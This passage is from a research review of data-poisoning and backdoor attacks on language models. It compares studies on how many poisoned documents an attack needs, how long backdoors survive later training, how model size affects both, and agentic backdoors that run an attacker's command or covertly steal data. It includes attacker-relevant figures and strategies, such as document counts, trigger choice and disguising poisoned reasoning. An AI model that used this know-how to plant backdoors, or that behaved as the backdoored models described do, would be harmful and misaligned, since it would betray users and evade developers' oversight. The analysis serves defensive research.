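Earlier studies of pretraining usually let the attacker poison a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which is a very large amount of text for a large model. Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents and trained 72 models from scratch to test whether the attack would still work as the models and their training sets grew.

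The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using a given amount of computation efficiently. The two smaller sizes also trained on half and on double that amount, giving eight combinations of model and dataset size. The researchers trained each combination with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran each version with three random seeds.

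The trigger made the model write gibberish. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, even though the 13-billion-parameter models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones.

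The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. The poison rates for the largest and smallest models were therefore

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

420,000 / 12,000,000,000 = 0.0035%

Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's training data would have taken 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents. One person could publish 250 web pages without attracting much notice, but is much less likely to publish 155,000 unnoticed.

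In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues trained the language-switching backdoor into a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, varying the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, but the model needed more of them in total when each batch contained more poison. A model updates its weights after each batch, and the researchers suspect that it needs a certain number of successive updates to learn a backdoor, so several poisoned examples in one update are partly wasted. An attacker whose pages are scattered through a web crawl would not have this problem.

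The largest training set in the experiment had 260 billion tokens. According to Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5, that model's training text has more than 10 trillion, at least 38 times as many. The number of poisoned examples needed stayed nearly constant across a similarly wide range of training set sizes in the experiment, so it may well stay nearly constant up to this larger size, but that is an extrapolation.

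### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed to plant this backdoor. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and had a near-trigger accuracy of 93%.

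They got similar results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. The language-switching backdoor's attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

The researchers then had a program search for simple formulas that fit these results. Let A be the attack success rate, k the poison count and M the total number of examples. For the GPT-3.5 experiment, the program found

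A = (2/M)^(0.9^k)

Solving for the poison count gives

k = [ln ln(M/2) − ln ln(1/A)] / ln(1/0.9)

The required number of poisoned examples depends on the size of the training set only through the logarithm of a logarithm, so it grows extremely slowly. For a success rate of 80%, increasing the training set from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the required number by about 17%, and increasing it from 1,000 to 2.27 million, the size of Olmo 3's reasoning set, raises it by about 24%. If the attacker had to poison a fixed fraction of the training set, they would need 100 times as many poisoned examples in the first case and 2,270 times as many in the second.

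The formula predicts the exact count poorly because the 0.9 is heavily rounded, but the rounding doesn't affect the percentages, since the 0.9 cancels out of them. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well, and their data stop at 100,000 examples.

The near-constant number also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. An 80% success rate took 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. An outsider doesn't know which setting the developer will use.

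Another complication in the Llama experiment is that, for every poisoned example, Souly and colleagues added a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. These added examples teach the model to distinguish requests with the trigger from requests without it, and they increased in proportion to the poisoned ones. They could therefore explain part of the apparent effect of the number of poisoned examples.

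### How long the backdoor lasts

Enough poisoned examples to install a backdoor may not be enough to make it last through further training. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining the language-switching model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate fell slowly. They compared three ways of mixing in the poison. All three backdoors started with almost perfect success but faded at different speeds, and one fell faster than another at first but ended with a higher success rate. With only three cases, the researchers drew no conclusion about why.

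When all the poisoned examples came at the beginning, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero.

The experiments also included a stand-in for safety training, which taught the model to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 to below 30%, and similar training cut it to nearly zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. This is encouraging for developers, but the training directly targeted the backdoor's behaviour. Ordinary safety training similarly targets backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, but it would be far less likely to target one that makes a model write insecure code.

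None of these models went through the full post-training of a commercial model, where model size may separately affect which backdoors survive. The behaviours were also simple, and Anthropic limits its summary of the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

### An attack in which the rate mattered

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report the opposite result for a different kind of attack. They told a teacher model to admire a subject, such as Catholicism, and to give short answers to ordinary requests. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the subject. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching brevity, but a student model trained on them became much more likely to name Catholicism as its favourite religion.

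In one test, mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked just as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. Both mixtures were 40% poisoned. If the number of poisoned examples had determined the effect, the second mixture should have worked better. The equal results could also mean that 2,000 poisoned examples were already enough for the maximum effect, but Draganov and colleagues found that success changed with the percentage across the mixtures they tried. The evidence is still narrow, since this test covered one student model and one subject.

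Neither number fully predicted success. When the student trained on 5,000 poisoned answers and no clean ones, it named Catholicism more than 50% of the time if the answers were to very open-ended requests, such as for a story, but less than 20% of the time if the requests were only moderately open-ended. The teacher probably has more room to express its preferences in a story than in a short factual answer.

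### Why the two results differ

The most likely reason is that Draganov and colleagues used no trigger in this test, because they wanted to change the model's preferences in general. Every clean example therefore trained the student to behave normally in the same kind of situation where the poison was supposed to work. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the clean data never contained the trigger, so it didn't directly train the model to behave normally when the trigger appeared.

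A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let N be the number of clean examples and p the share of them that contain the trigger. Among all the examples with the trigger, the poisoned share is

k / (k + pN)

For 250 poisoned examples, this gives:

| How often clean examples contain the trigger | Poisoned share with 10,000 clean examples | Poisoned share with 1 million clean examples |
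|---|---|---|
| Never (a rare string) | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 (an ordinary topic) | 96% | 20% |
| Always (an attack without a trigger) | 2.4% | 0.025% |

When p is 0, only the number of poisoned examples matters, however much clean data is added. The formula becomes the ordinary poison rate when p is 1. The share explains why two careful experiments could get different results, but it doesn't predict the attack success rate, because a model can generalise from other examples.

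Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that corrupted text makes a model worse at predicting clean text. This damage, which also needs no trigger, follows an approximate power law in the poison rate. Draganov and colleagues also found that filling up a dataset with clean examples weakened their attack more than filling it up with poisoned answers to narrow factual questions, which had little effect of their own.

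The two attacks differ in other ways, however. Gibberish is an obvious pattern, while each filtered answer carries at most a faint hint of the teacher's preference. Draganov and colleagues built a version with a trigger, using 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples, in which mentions of Ronald Reagan made the model favour Catholicism. Varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in that version would show whether the trigger explains the difference.

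The middle row of the table matters most for attacks on reasoning. In the experiment by Foerster and colleagues, the trigger was a type of maths problem, and 60 poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones were enough to divert some reasoning traces. A much larger reasoning dataset might contain 2,000 ordinary solutions to the same type of problem, so even 210 poisoned examples would make up only 9.5% of the examples of that type. Foerster and colleagues never varied the amount of clean data, so their results don't show whether the near-constant count applies to their attack.

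### When clean data strengthens the backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean data made a backdoor stronger. They told a teacher model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a certain name. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned the same model on 5,000 of these lists.

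Trained on the poison alone, the student never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the trigger name, and never if it contained another name.

The longer training that comes with more data does not explain the result. The student still wrote no German after the same number of training steps on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, it wrote German at most 4% of the time.

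The count still mattered. With 100,000 clean lists, the results at the end of training were:

| Poisoned lists | German replies to the trigger name |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 18% |
| 650 | 33% |
| 1,500 | 70% |
| 5,000 | 72% |

When Clarke and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poison rate, the success rate rose from 0% with no poison to almost 59% with 30% of the lists poisoned, then fell to 0% when all of them were. A repeat gave a lower peak at a slightly different poison rate, so the overall rise and fall is more reliable than the height of the peak.

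The backdoor also depends on the kind of clean data used. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers brought German replies down to 0%. Replacing half of them weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it. Training a model on one batch of data alone may therefore be a poor way to judge that batch.

The effect also appeared with visible poisoned examples, not only with signals hidden in lists of numbers. In one experiment, 600 answers giving outdated names for birds led Qwen3-8B to write like someone from the 19th century in about 8% of its responses to the trigger name. Adding 20,000 current bird names from other users raised this to about 72%. A small classifier of handwritten digits showed the same pattern.

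Clean data isn't always necessary. Without any, 200 poisoned examples of risky financial advice and a trigger were enough to make the model misbehave in at least 44% of responses. Contrast with clean data seems to be necessary only when the poisoned examples alone have a simpler explanation than the trigger.

### A regression that explains the effect

Clarke and colleagues formalise this idea with ridge regression, a statistical method that fits data while penalising large coefficients. Their model has two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name). Let u be the part of the German-speaking trait that the student associates with the task, and v the part it associates with the trigger.

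A poisoned example contains both features and comes from a teacher with the full trait, so a perfect fit requires u + v = 1. A clean example contains only the task and lacks the trait, so a perfect fit requires u = 0. With k poisoned and N clean examples, training minimises

k(1 − u − v)² + Nu² + au² + cv²

The last two terms are the penalty for moving away from the original model. The number c is much larger than a because a name is a small part of the prompt, so the weights have to change more for the name to have the same effect. This version assumes that the clean examples differ from the poisoned ones only in the trigger and the trait. For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set a = 50 and c = 1,500.

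Without clean data, associating the trait entirely with the task (u = 1, v = 0) gives a loss of 50, far below the 1,500 from associating it entirely with the trigger (u = 0, v = 1). If the developer adds 5,000 clean examples, the loss from the task association rises to 5,050, because it is now wrong about every clean example, while the loss from the trigger association stays at 1,500.

The best solution is usually a mixture of the two. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

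v = 1 / (1 + c/k + c/(a + N))

and u = v × c/(a + N). Here are some results:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Task (u) | Trigger (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The test questions were ordinary conversation unrelated to lists of numbers, so only v could affect the answers. This explains why 100,000 poisoned examples had so little effect on their own, and why a minimum number is still needed however much clean data there is. General instructions don't contain the number task, so they leave v at 0.03. The value 0.76 is close to the observed 72% only by coincidence, since nobody fitted the constants to the data.

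The same formula can also make the number of poisoned examples needed nearly constant. As N grows, c/(a + N) shrinks towards zero and v approaches k/(k + c), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. With 5,000 poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 100,000 to 10 million raises v only from 0.760 to 0.769. The pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues may all have been in this flat region, because ordinary text without the trigger provided plenty of contrast even for the smallest model.

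The regression fails in some cases. A smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data, which the formula rules out. The regression also doesn't account for batches. With 500 poisoned lists, Qwen3-8B peaked at 10% and 24% German in two runs with 25,000 clean lists, but at 0% and 2% with 200,000, when most batches contained no poison. Poison still worked in the pretraining experiments, where it was spread much more thinly, so this limit must depend on something else about the training. Clarke and colleagues used two small language models, mostly training adapters, and they describe the regression as a simplified hypothesis.

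Clean examples can also make a backdoor more precise, even if the model doesn't need them to learn the behaviour. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model to steal data covertly during its ordinary work once the date reached a chosen year. Across 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. Among the models that learned the backdoor, 31 of the 36 trained with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones misbehaved on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger, compared with only 7 of the 27 trained with more poisoned examples than clean ones. An attacker who uses too many poisoned examples relative to clean ones therefore risks producing a model that steals data on any date, which is much easier to catch.

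### How much poison could any method tolerate?

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) consider the best possible defence rather than ordinary training. Suppose that even the most data-efficient learning method needs n clean examples to classify a particular input reliably. They conjecture that, with a training set of M examples, no method can tolerate more than M/n poisoned ones, give or take a constant factor.

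For example, if a task needs 1,000 clean examples and the training set has 10 million, the limit is about 10,000 poisoned examples. The intuition is that with 10,000 poisoned examples in the training set, a random sample of 1,000 would contain one on average. Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for several simple classification problems, against an attacker who knows how the clean data is distributed and can remove examples as well as add them.

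This is compatible with a near-constant count, even though the tolerable amount of poison grows in proportion to the training set, because M/n is a ceiling for the best defence and ordinary training may fall far below it. Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence that would come close to the ceiling if the conjecture is true, divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A poisoned example can corrupt only the model trained on its part.

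This would greatly limit the size of a language model. To guarantee a majority against 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need to split the training data into 501 parts. If the dataset had 260 billion tokens, each part would have about 519 million, enough to train a model with 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The developer would be replacing one model of 13 billion parameters with 501 models, each 500 times smaller. The ceiling shows that a large dataset contains enough clean information to outweigh the poison, but ordinary training doesn't use it this way.

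The conjecture also fits the near-constant count better when the input in question contains the trigger. Wang and colleagues proved it for some problems, including pure memorisation, where the training data covers m unrelated inputs and the answer to one doesn't help predict the others. A learner then needs about m examples to have a good chance of seeing the input in question. The tolerable amount of poison is about M/m, which is the number of times that input appears in the data. A rare trigger never appears in clean data, so on this view the tolerance would stay close to zero however large the dataset became.

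A language model does more than memorise. It can also learn from other text that a meaningless string usually changes nothing, and the attacker has to overcome that expectation. That may be why 100 poisoned documents were not enough. The conjecture cannot predict that 250 would be enough, because it leaves out constant factors and nobody knows n for such an input.

### Does complex behaviour need more data?

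Souly and colleagues left open whether the required number grows with the complexity of the behaviour. Later experiments with agents suggest that it might, but the comparison is rough:

| Experiment | Behaviour | Poison required |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Switching language | 50 to 90 examples |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Writing gibberish | More than 100 documents, at most 250 |
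| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning | Adding a hidden action to ordinary work | At least 750 examples, usually 1,000 or more |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretraining | Running an attacker's command as an agent | 100 million tokens for about 93% success |

Pallakonda and colleagues counted a backdoor as installed only if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that threshold, even when 49% of the data was poisoned. Above 750, the outcome depended heavily on chance, and four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. The researchers conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters rather than their share of the data, but they varied the amount of clean data only about fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, while Souly and colleagues varied it a hundredfold in their fine-tuning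 tests.

The gap between 90 examples and 750 is also hard to interpret because the two experiments used different models, training settings and definitions of success. In the language-switching test, changing only the learning rate raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 million tokens of poison, about 240 times the 420,000 that were enough for gibberish. Its test was harder because the backdoor had to last through clean post-training. The agent had 32 attempts at each task, and the attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one. The attack still worked some of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the gibberish experiment. A small dose may therefore install a weak backdoor in an agent, and a reliable one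 may need more poison. All of the models in this experiment trained on 100 billion tokens, so the results can't separate the effect of the poisoning rate from the effect of the total amount of poison.

Both agents' backdoors were dangerous but fairly simple, since each only had to produce one fixed command at the right moment. It would be much harder to make a model secretly serve someone's interests, because the model would have to recognise opportunities that the attacker never foresaw. There is no good estimate of how many varied prompts and responses training a model to do this would take.

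Poisoned reasoning traces might reduce the number of poisoned examples needed. A trace can show the model how to identify whose interests are at stake, consider what would help them and choose an action. If the model learned to reason this way, it could do so in new situations without an example of each. Supervised fine-tuning is well suited to teaching this because it can use traces that the model would never have written. In reinforcement learning, a clean model would hardly ever produce disloyal reasoning for the reward to strengthen.

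An acknowledged weakness of this argument is that such traces would be easy to spot if they were in plain language. They would openly discuss serving the attacker, both in the training data and in the finished model's output. An attacker could disguise them, but vaguer reasoning might teach the goal less well.

We also don't know whether a model would learn the strategy or just the style. The model that Foerster and colleagues poisoned rarely combined the planted steps into a longer chain. That is discouraging for the attacker, but their examples had correct answers, which makes the experiment a poor test of this idea. A fairer test would compare examples that pair disloyal reasoning with disloyal actions against the same number of examples that show only the actions.

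## Model size and survival through later training

Souly and colleagues found that a simple backdoor takes about as many poisoned documents to plant in a large model as in a small one. Size could still matter in two ways. A larger model might learn a stronger backdoor from the same poison, or it might keep more of the backdoor through later clean training. Many studies merge the two because they test only the finished model, where

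final success rate = success rate before clean training × share that survives

These invented figures show how one result can have two causes:

| Model | Success before clean training | Share that survives | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Large, learns better | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Large, keeps more | 40% | 100% | 40% |

If larger models learn backdoors better, developers should put more effort into filtering training data as models grow. If larger models are better at keeping backdoors through later training, further training on clean data will become less effective at removing them.

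### Sleeper Agents and its replications

The belief that backdoors persist in large models comes mainly from *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained backdoors into Anthropic's Claude models and then tried to remove them. One backdoor made a model write secure code when the prompt gave one year and insecure code when it gave the next. Another made it repeat a hostile sentence whenever a certain tag appeared. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness did not remove the backdoors, and neither did adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises it. The backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in models trained with reasoning about how to deceive their trainers.

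The researchers ran the training themselves, so the study provides evidence about how long a strong backdoor lasts but little about whether an outsider could plant one.

Later results have been less consistent. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to rebuild the hostile-sentence backdoor in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The training sets had between 100,000 and 470,000 examples, half of them with the trigger, and the backdoor initially had a 100% success rate in every model. The replicators then tried clean fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful responses or helpful responses written in the style of a pirate.

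| Model | Trained on answers from a model that had reasoned first | Optimiser | After ordinary responses | After pirate responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

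(An optimiser is the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its weights.)

The backdoor that best survived later training was in a small model. When the replicators used the same recipe for both sizes (the first and fourth rows), ordinary fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from the large model but failed to remove it from the small one. They treat this as weak evidence because other people's backdoors in small models had been easy to remove, and because they used different clean-up settings for the two sizes. The result doesn't directly contradict *Sleeper Agents*, because Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, while the replicators used only supervised fine-tuning.

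Reasoning made the backdoor less durable in the replication, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found that it made the backdoor more durable. In the replication's "yes" rows, a model reasoned privately before each ordinary answer, and the replicators deleted the reasoning before training. The original training data may have contained more copies of the hostile response in the version with reasoning, which alone could explain the difference. The replication is also a poor test of whether a model that writes a trace before it answers will keep a backdoor for longer, because the triggered response was the same fixed sentence with or without the reasoning.

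The pirate training hid the backdoor rather than removing it. When the replicators taught the models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. In some runs with ordinary responses, the backdoor disappeared early and then returned as the same clean training continued. A low backdoor success rate right after clean-up training may therefore be temporary.

In other tests on small models, backdoors were much easier to remove. A blog post also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026) reports removing a similar backdoor from Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, with one pass over 1,000 examples. But some of those examples paired the trigger with a normal response, so the method required knowing the trigger. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) used clean data instead. A simple backdoor vanished from a model with 1.5 billion parameters,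 and its success rate fell below 5% in one with 1 billion. A backdoor made by editing the weights directly lasted better in larger models, but its success rates were only around 50%.

### Do larger models learn more from the same poison?

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) studied only how models learn poisoned behavior. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. One kind of poison taught the models to answer harmful requests, and another taught them political bias. The third planted a backdoor, like the one in *Sleeper Agents*, that made them add a security flaw to code when the prompt gave a particular year.

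The researchers scored each model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning, and took the difference as the amount it had learned. They then fitted

amount learned = α + β log N

where N is the number of parameters and each family has its own α. A positive β means that larger models learn more. These are the results after five passes through the data. The third column assumes natural logarithms:

| Poison | β | Extra score for a model ten times larger | p-value |
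|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.06 | 0.129 |

The scores run from 0 to 1, so the first two effects are fairly large. The effect for the backdoor is smaller and could be due to chance. The evidence for the trend is therefore strongest for the two kinds of poison that have no trigger.

Google's Gemma-2 was the one family in which larger models learned less. Bowen and colleagues put the probability that this reversal is real at 96% for harmful requests and over 99% for political bias, but at only 64% for the code backdoor. Without Gemma-2, the upward trend for the backdoor becomes statistically significant from the second pass onwards. This gives the trend some support, but excluding the one family that doesn't fit will nearly always make a trend look stronger.

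The cause of the exception is unknown. Bowen and colleagues suggest it may come from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. They also note that the smallest Gemma-2 was unusually easy to poison for its size, so the larger ones may be typical for theirs.

OpenAI's models also complicate the link between size and vulnerability. Most of those that Bowen and colleagues tested did not learn the code backdoor at all, and the one that clearly did was GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI sells as the small version of GPT-4o. Earlier evidence was mixed too. Bowen and colleagues recount that when Wan and colleagues poisoned models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters in 2023, the two larger models were easier to fool in one test, but the largest was the hardest to damage in another.

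A plausible reason for the general trend is that larger models learn more from each example, including poisoned ones. Bowen and colleagues also suggest that safety training might be easier to undo in larger models. That could explain why these models learned to answer harmful requests, but it explains the code backdoor less well.

Bowen and colleagues did no clean training after poisoning their models. They combine their results with *Sleeper Agents* to warn that backdoors may become easier to insert and harder to remove as models grow. This could well be true, but the trend behind the claim about insertion wasn't significant for backdoors, and the claim about removal rests on a finding that others have had trouble reproducing.

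### Do larger models keep more of it?

To measure survival alone, a researcher should start with backdoors of equal strength. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. Their attacker supplies a model containing a backdoor, which makes it send out a file of secrets when a trigger appears in code. An unsuspecting developer then turns the model into a coding agent with 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on clean coding tasks, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning.

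| Parameters | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Backdoor survival doesn't rise steadily with model size. The middle model kept the most of its backdoor behavior through later training, and the largest kept about as much as the smallest. But the three models differ in more than size. The largest belongs to a newer generation and uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so it may act like a much smaller model in some respects.

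The order of the models also depends on where the trigger appears. In the table, it appeared at a random point in the agent's work. When Zhan and colleagues placed it at the first possible point instead, the final success rates rose with model size, from 0% to 2% to 12%. Each rate comes from 100 prompts, so a gap of one or two points is not meaningful, but the gap between 0% and 12% is unlikely to be due to chance.

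Supervised fine-tuning weakened the backdoor, and the reinforcement learning that followed had almost no further effect. This makes sense because the reward depended on solving clean coding tasks, which did not contain the trigger, so the model was never penalised for obeying it. Supervised fine-tuning also ran for twenty times as many steps, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning weakens the backdoor less per step.

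The survival rates are for an attacker who made no special effort to make the backdoor last. Zhan and colleagues showed that an attacker who prepares the model for later training can achieve a final rate of 76% instead of 20% in the model with 7 billion parameters.

### From poisoned pretraining to a finished agent

An outsider who poisons web text succeeds only if the model learns the backdoor in pretraining and keeps it through all later training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues, is the best test of this whole process. Its backdoor makes an agent run an attacker's command.

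The experiment used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. At the main dose, roughly 500,000 short poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the tokens. The models then went through clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to become agents that work by typing commands into a computer.

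There were two triggers. One was a rare string, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent will read it. The other was an ordinary string, a company's name inside a file path, which a user might type without any help from the attacker. The researchers trained each version three times with different random seeds. These are the final success rates, with the lowest and highest of the three runs in brackets:

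| Parameters | Ordinary string | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5 to 30.6) | 2.1% (0.0 to 3.6) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4 to 83.5) | 4.0% (0.3 to 9.4) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9 to 96.7) | 10.5% (3.8 to 20.0) |

The averages rise with model size for both triggers, but chance also had a large effect. For the ordinary string, the highest result among the smallest models exceeded the lowest among the middle-sized ones (30.6% against 24.4%). Only the largest model was clearly above the others, and only for that trigger.

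The poison almost certainly caused the behaviour. Models trained without poison never produced the command, and after post-training the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so a developer who looked only at test scores would not notice the backdoor.

The style of the poisoned documents mattered at least as much as the size of the model. All these figures come from the more effective of two styles. With the other style, the largest model's final success rate was 3.2% for the ordinary string and 0.0% for the rare one.

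#### One success in 32 tries

The 92.7% success rate is the share of prompts on which the agent obeyed the trigger at least once in 32 tries, not the share of all tries on which it obeyed. The researchers argue that this is the right measure because a widely used agent will encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs it to work only once.

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 32 is

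1 − (1 − p)³²

This grows quickly. A backdoor that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once on 27.5% of prompts, and one that works 10% of the time on 96.6%. The paper's appendix also gives the single-try rates, so we can compare the formula with what happened:

| Trigger and parameters | Single try | Formula for 32 tries | Observed in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 20% | 13.1% |
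| Ordinary, 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 98% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary, 4 billion | 50.9% | 100% | 92.7% |
| Rare, 0.6 billion | 0.1% | 3% | 2.1% |
| Rare, 1.7 billion | 0.4% | 12% | 4.0% |
| Rare, 4 billion | 1.8% | 44% | 10.5% |

The formula is always too high because it assumes that every prompt has the same p, but the backdoor evidently works much more often on some prompts than on others. For the rare string in the largest model, about nine prompts in ten never produced the command in 32 tries, while the rest produced it in about 17% of tries (1.8 divided by 10.5).

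The observed 10.5% is the right estimate if the agent repeats one request 32 times. If it encounters the trigger in 32 unrelated requests, the formula's 44% is closer because each request is independent. An agent in wide use is more like the second case, so the headline figure for the rare string may understate the danger.

How steep the size trend looks also depends on the measure. For the ordinary string, the rate of at least one success in 32 tries rose sevenfold from the smallest model to the largest, while the single-try rate rose about seventyfold. Because a rate cannot exceed 100%, a trend flattens as it nears that limit.

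#### Learning or keeping?

Xinyan Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at carrying a rare association through post-training. Their results don't settle this, because the success rate right after pretraining reveals little about what a model has learned. At that point the model doesn't yet know the conversation format, so it hardly ever writes the command in the test even if it has learned the link. The first informative measurement comes after supervised fine-tuning:

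| Trigger and parameters | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary, 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary, 4 billion | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare, 0.6 billion | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare, 1.7 billion | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare, 4 billion | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

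Nearly all of the difference between model sizes already existed after supervised fine-tuning. In later training, every model kept most of its backdoor for the ordinary string. The large model may therefore have learned more of the backdoor in pretraining, lost less of it during supervised fine-tuning, or both. Teaching a copy of each pretrained model only the conversation format, with as few examples as possible, would help distinguish these explanations by showing how strong the backdoor was before the main fine-tuning.

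The last two stages were also very light. The report on Olmo 3 gives a sense of what a large developer might use:

| Stage | Xinyan Hu and colleagues | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 144,000 examples | About 2.27 million examples |
| Preference training | 9,369 pairs | 200,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | 200 tasks | About 105,000 prompts |

A backdoor that survives 200 reinforcement-learning tasks might not survive 100,000. However, more training does not necessarily weaken a backdoor if the trigger never appears, and the later stages had little effect in both this experiment and Zhan and colleagues'. The result for supervised fine-tuning is stronger because the models trained on those 144,000 examples five times.

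#### Smaller doses

A dose of 0.1% is far beyond most outsiders, so Xinyan Hu and colleagues also tried lower doses of the rare-string poison in the largest model. They could afford only one run for each:

| Poison rate | Documents | At least one success in 32 | Single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

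The lowest rate used roughly as much poisoned text as the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues, and it produced a real but very weak backdoor. The command appeared for 14 of 1,000 prompts with the trigger and for none without it. This dose worked slightly better than one twenty times larger, almost certainly by chance.

With 250 documents, the number that was enough for gibberish, the agents did not produce the command in any of five runs covering all three model sizes. Two differences between the experiments may partly explain this. The documents were much shorter, about 200 tokens each instead of 1,680, so the same number held only about an eighth as much text. The backdoor also had to survive post-training, while Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish during and straight after pretraining. A document count from one experiment can't be applied to another behaviour without allowing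 for these differences.

The most worrying combination is the ordinary string in the largest model, where it worked far better than the rare one. The researchers tested this combination only with 250 documents and with about 500,000, so nobody knows where between those two numbers it starts to work.

### Would a frontier model be more vulnerable?

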